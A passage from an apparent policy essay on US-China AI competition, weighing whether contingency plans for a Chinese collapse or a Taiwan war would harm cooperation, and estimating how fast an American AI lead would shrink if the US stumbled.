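### Would planning for a disaster look like hoping for one?

Plans of this kind could damage the cooperation they are meant to protect. Chinese military planners already fear foreign support for separatists. If they obtained an American paper on how to use a revolt in Xinjiang to extend the US lead in AI, they would probably see it as proof of that support.

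The contingency plan would be much harder to justify if it made Beijing less cooperative. Suppose this lowered the main strategy's payoff in the table by half a unit, whether or not the event happened. The total loss from the plan would then be 0.6 units, and the plan would be worth having only if the event's probability were above 30%, which is higher than the central estimate for any war over Taiwan.

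Planning for lost supplies rather than for China's downfall would avoid much of the problem. A scenario in which Taiwan supplies no chips for a year is useful whoever is to blame. A government could publish its plan for that scenario and invite Chinese researchers to take part in an exercise. The plan should also leave out any measure that would make a crisis more likely, such as support for separatists.

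This reply works less well for a collapse of the Chinese state. Other governments would want to know who controlled China's chips and unpublished models, and they would probably plan for that in secret. China's leaders will also judge American intentions by what the US government does. With new chip restrictions arriving just before a friendly summit, careful wording in a planning document may not reassure anyone.

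### If America makes the mistake

Focusing on China overlooks the possibility that the United States will blunder instead. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, describes a war over Taiwan that takes place while American forces are tied down by wars in Ukraine and Iran. China takes the island, economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble, and Chinese AI becomes the best in the world by 2030 or earlier. The post presents this as one scenario among several and gives no probability.

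One commenter adds that losing Taiwan's chips might leave China with about as much computing power as the United States, so neither could risk slowing down for safety. That conclusion seems hasty, since American developers would keep their large existing stock of chips. Another commenter thinks a collapse in trade could severely slow AI in both countries.

A domestic crisis, such as a financial panic, could weaken American research even without a war. Politics can also distract the government. Elections preoccupied the American team in many games of Intelligence Rising, but the rules include elections, so the players had little choice.

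The American lead would shrink quickly in such a crisis. If American research ran at half speed while Chinese research continued normally, a seven-month lead would be gone in 14 months. If Chinese research also slowed, to 80% of its normal speed, because its developers had fewer American advances to learn from, the lead would last almost two years. American developers might then cut safety work to stay ahead, or Chinese developers might take the lead with whatever precautions they had.

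A Chinese strategist could draw up the same payoff table with the countries reversed, and waiting for America to decline would be just as poor a plan. Most of the preparations, including the incident channel, the chip register and the rules for the first weeks, would be useful in a crisis in either country, which also makes them easier to justify. If an American crisis with the same effect were as likely as the Chinese one, at 4%, and the two were unlikely to coincide, the chance of needing the plan would be about 8%. That is above the 5% threshold even without counting other wars over Taiwan.
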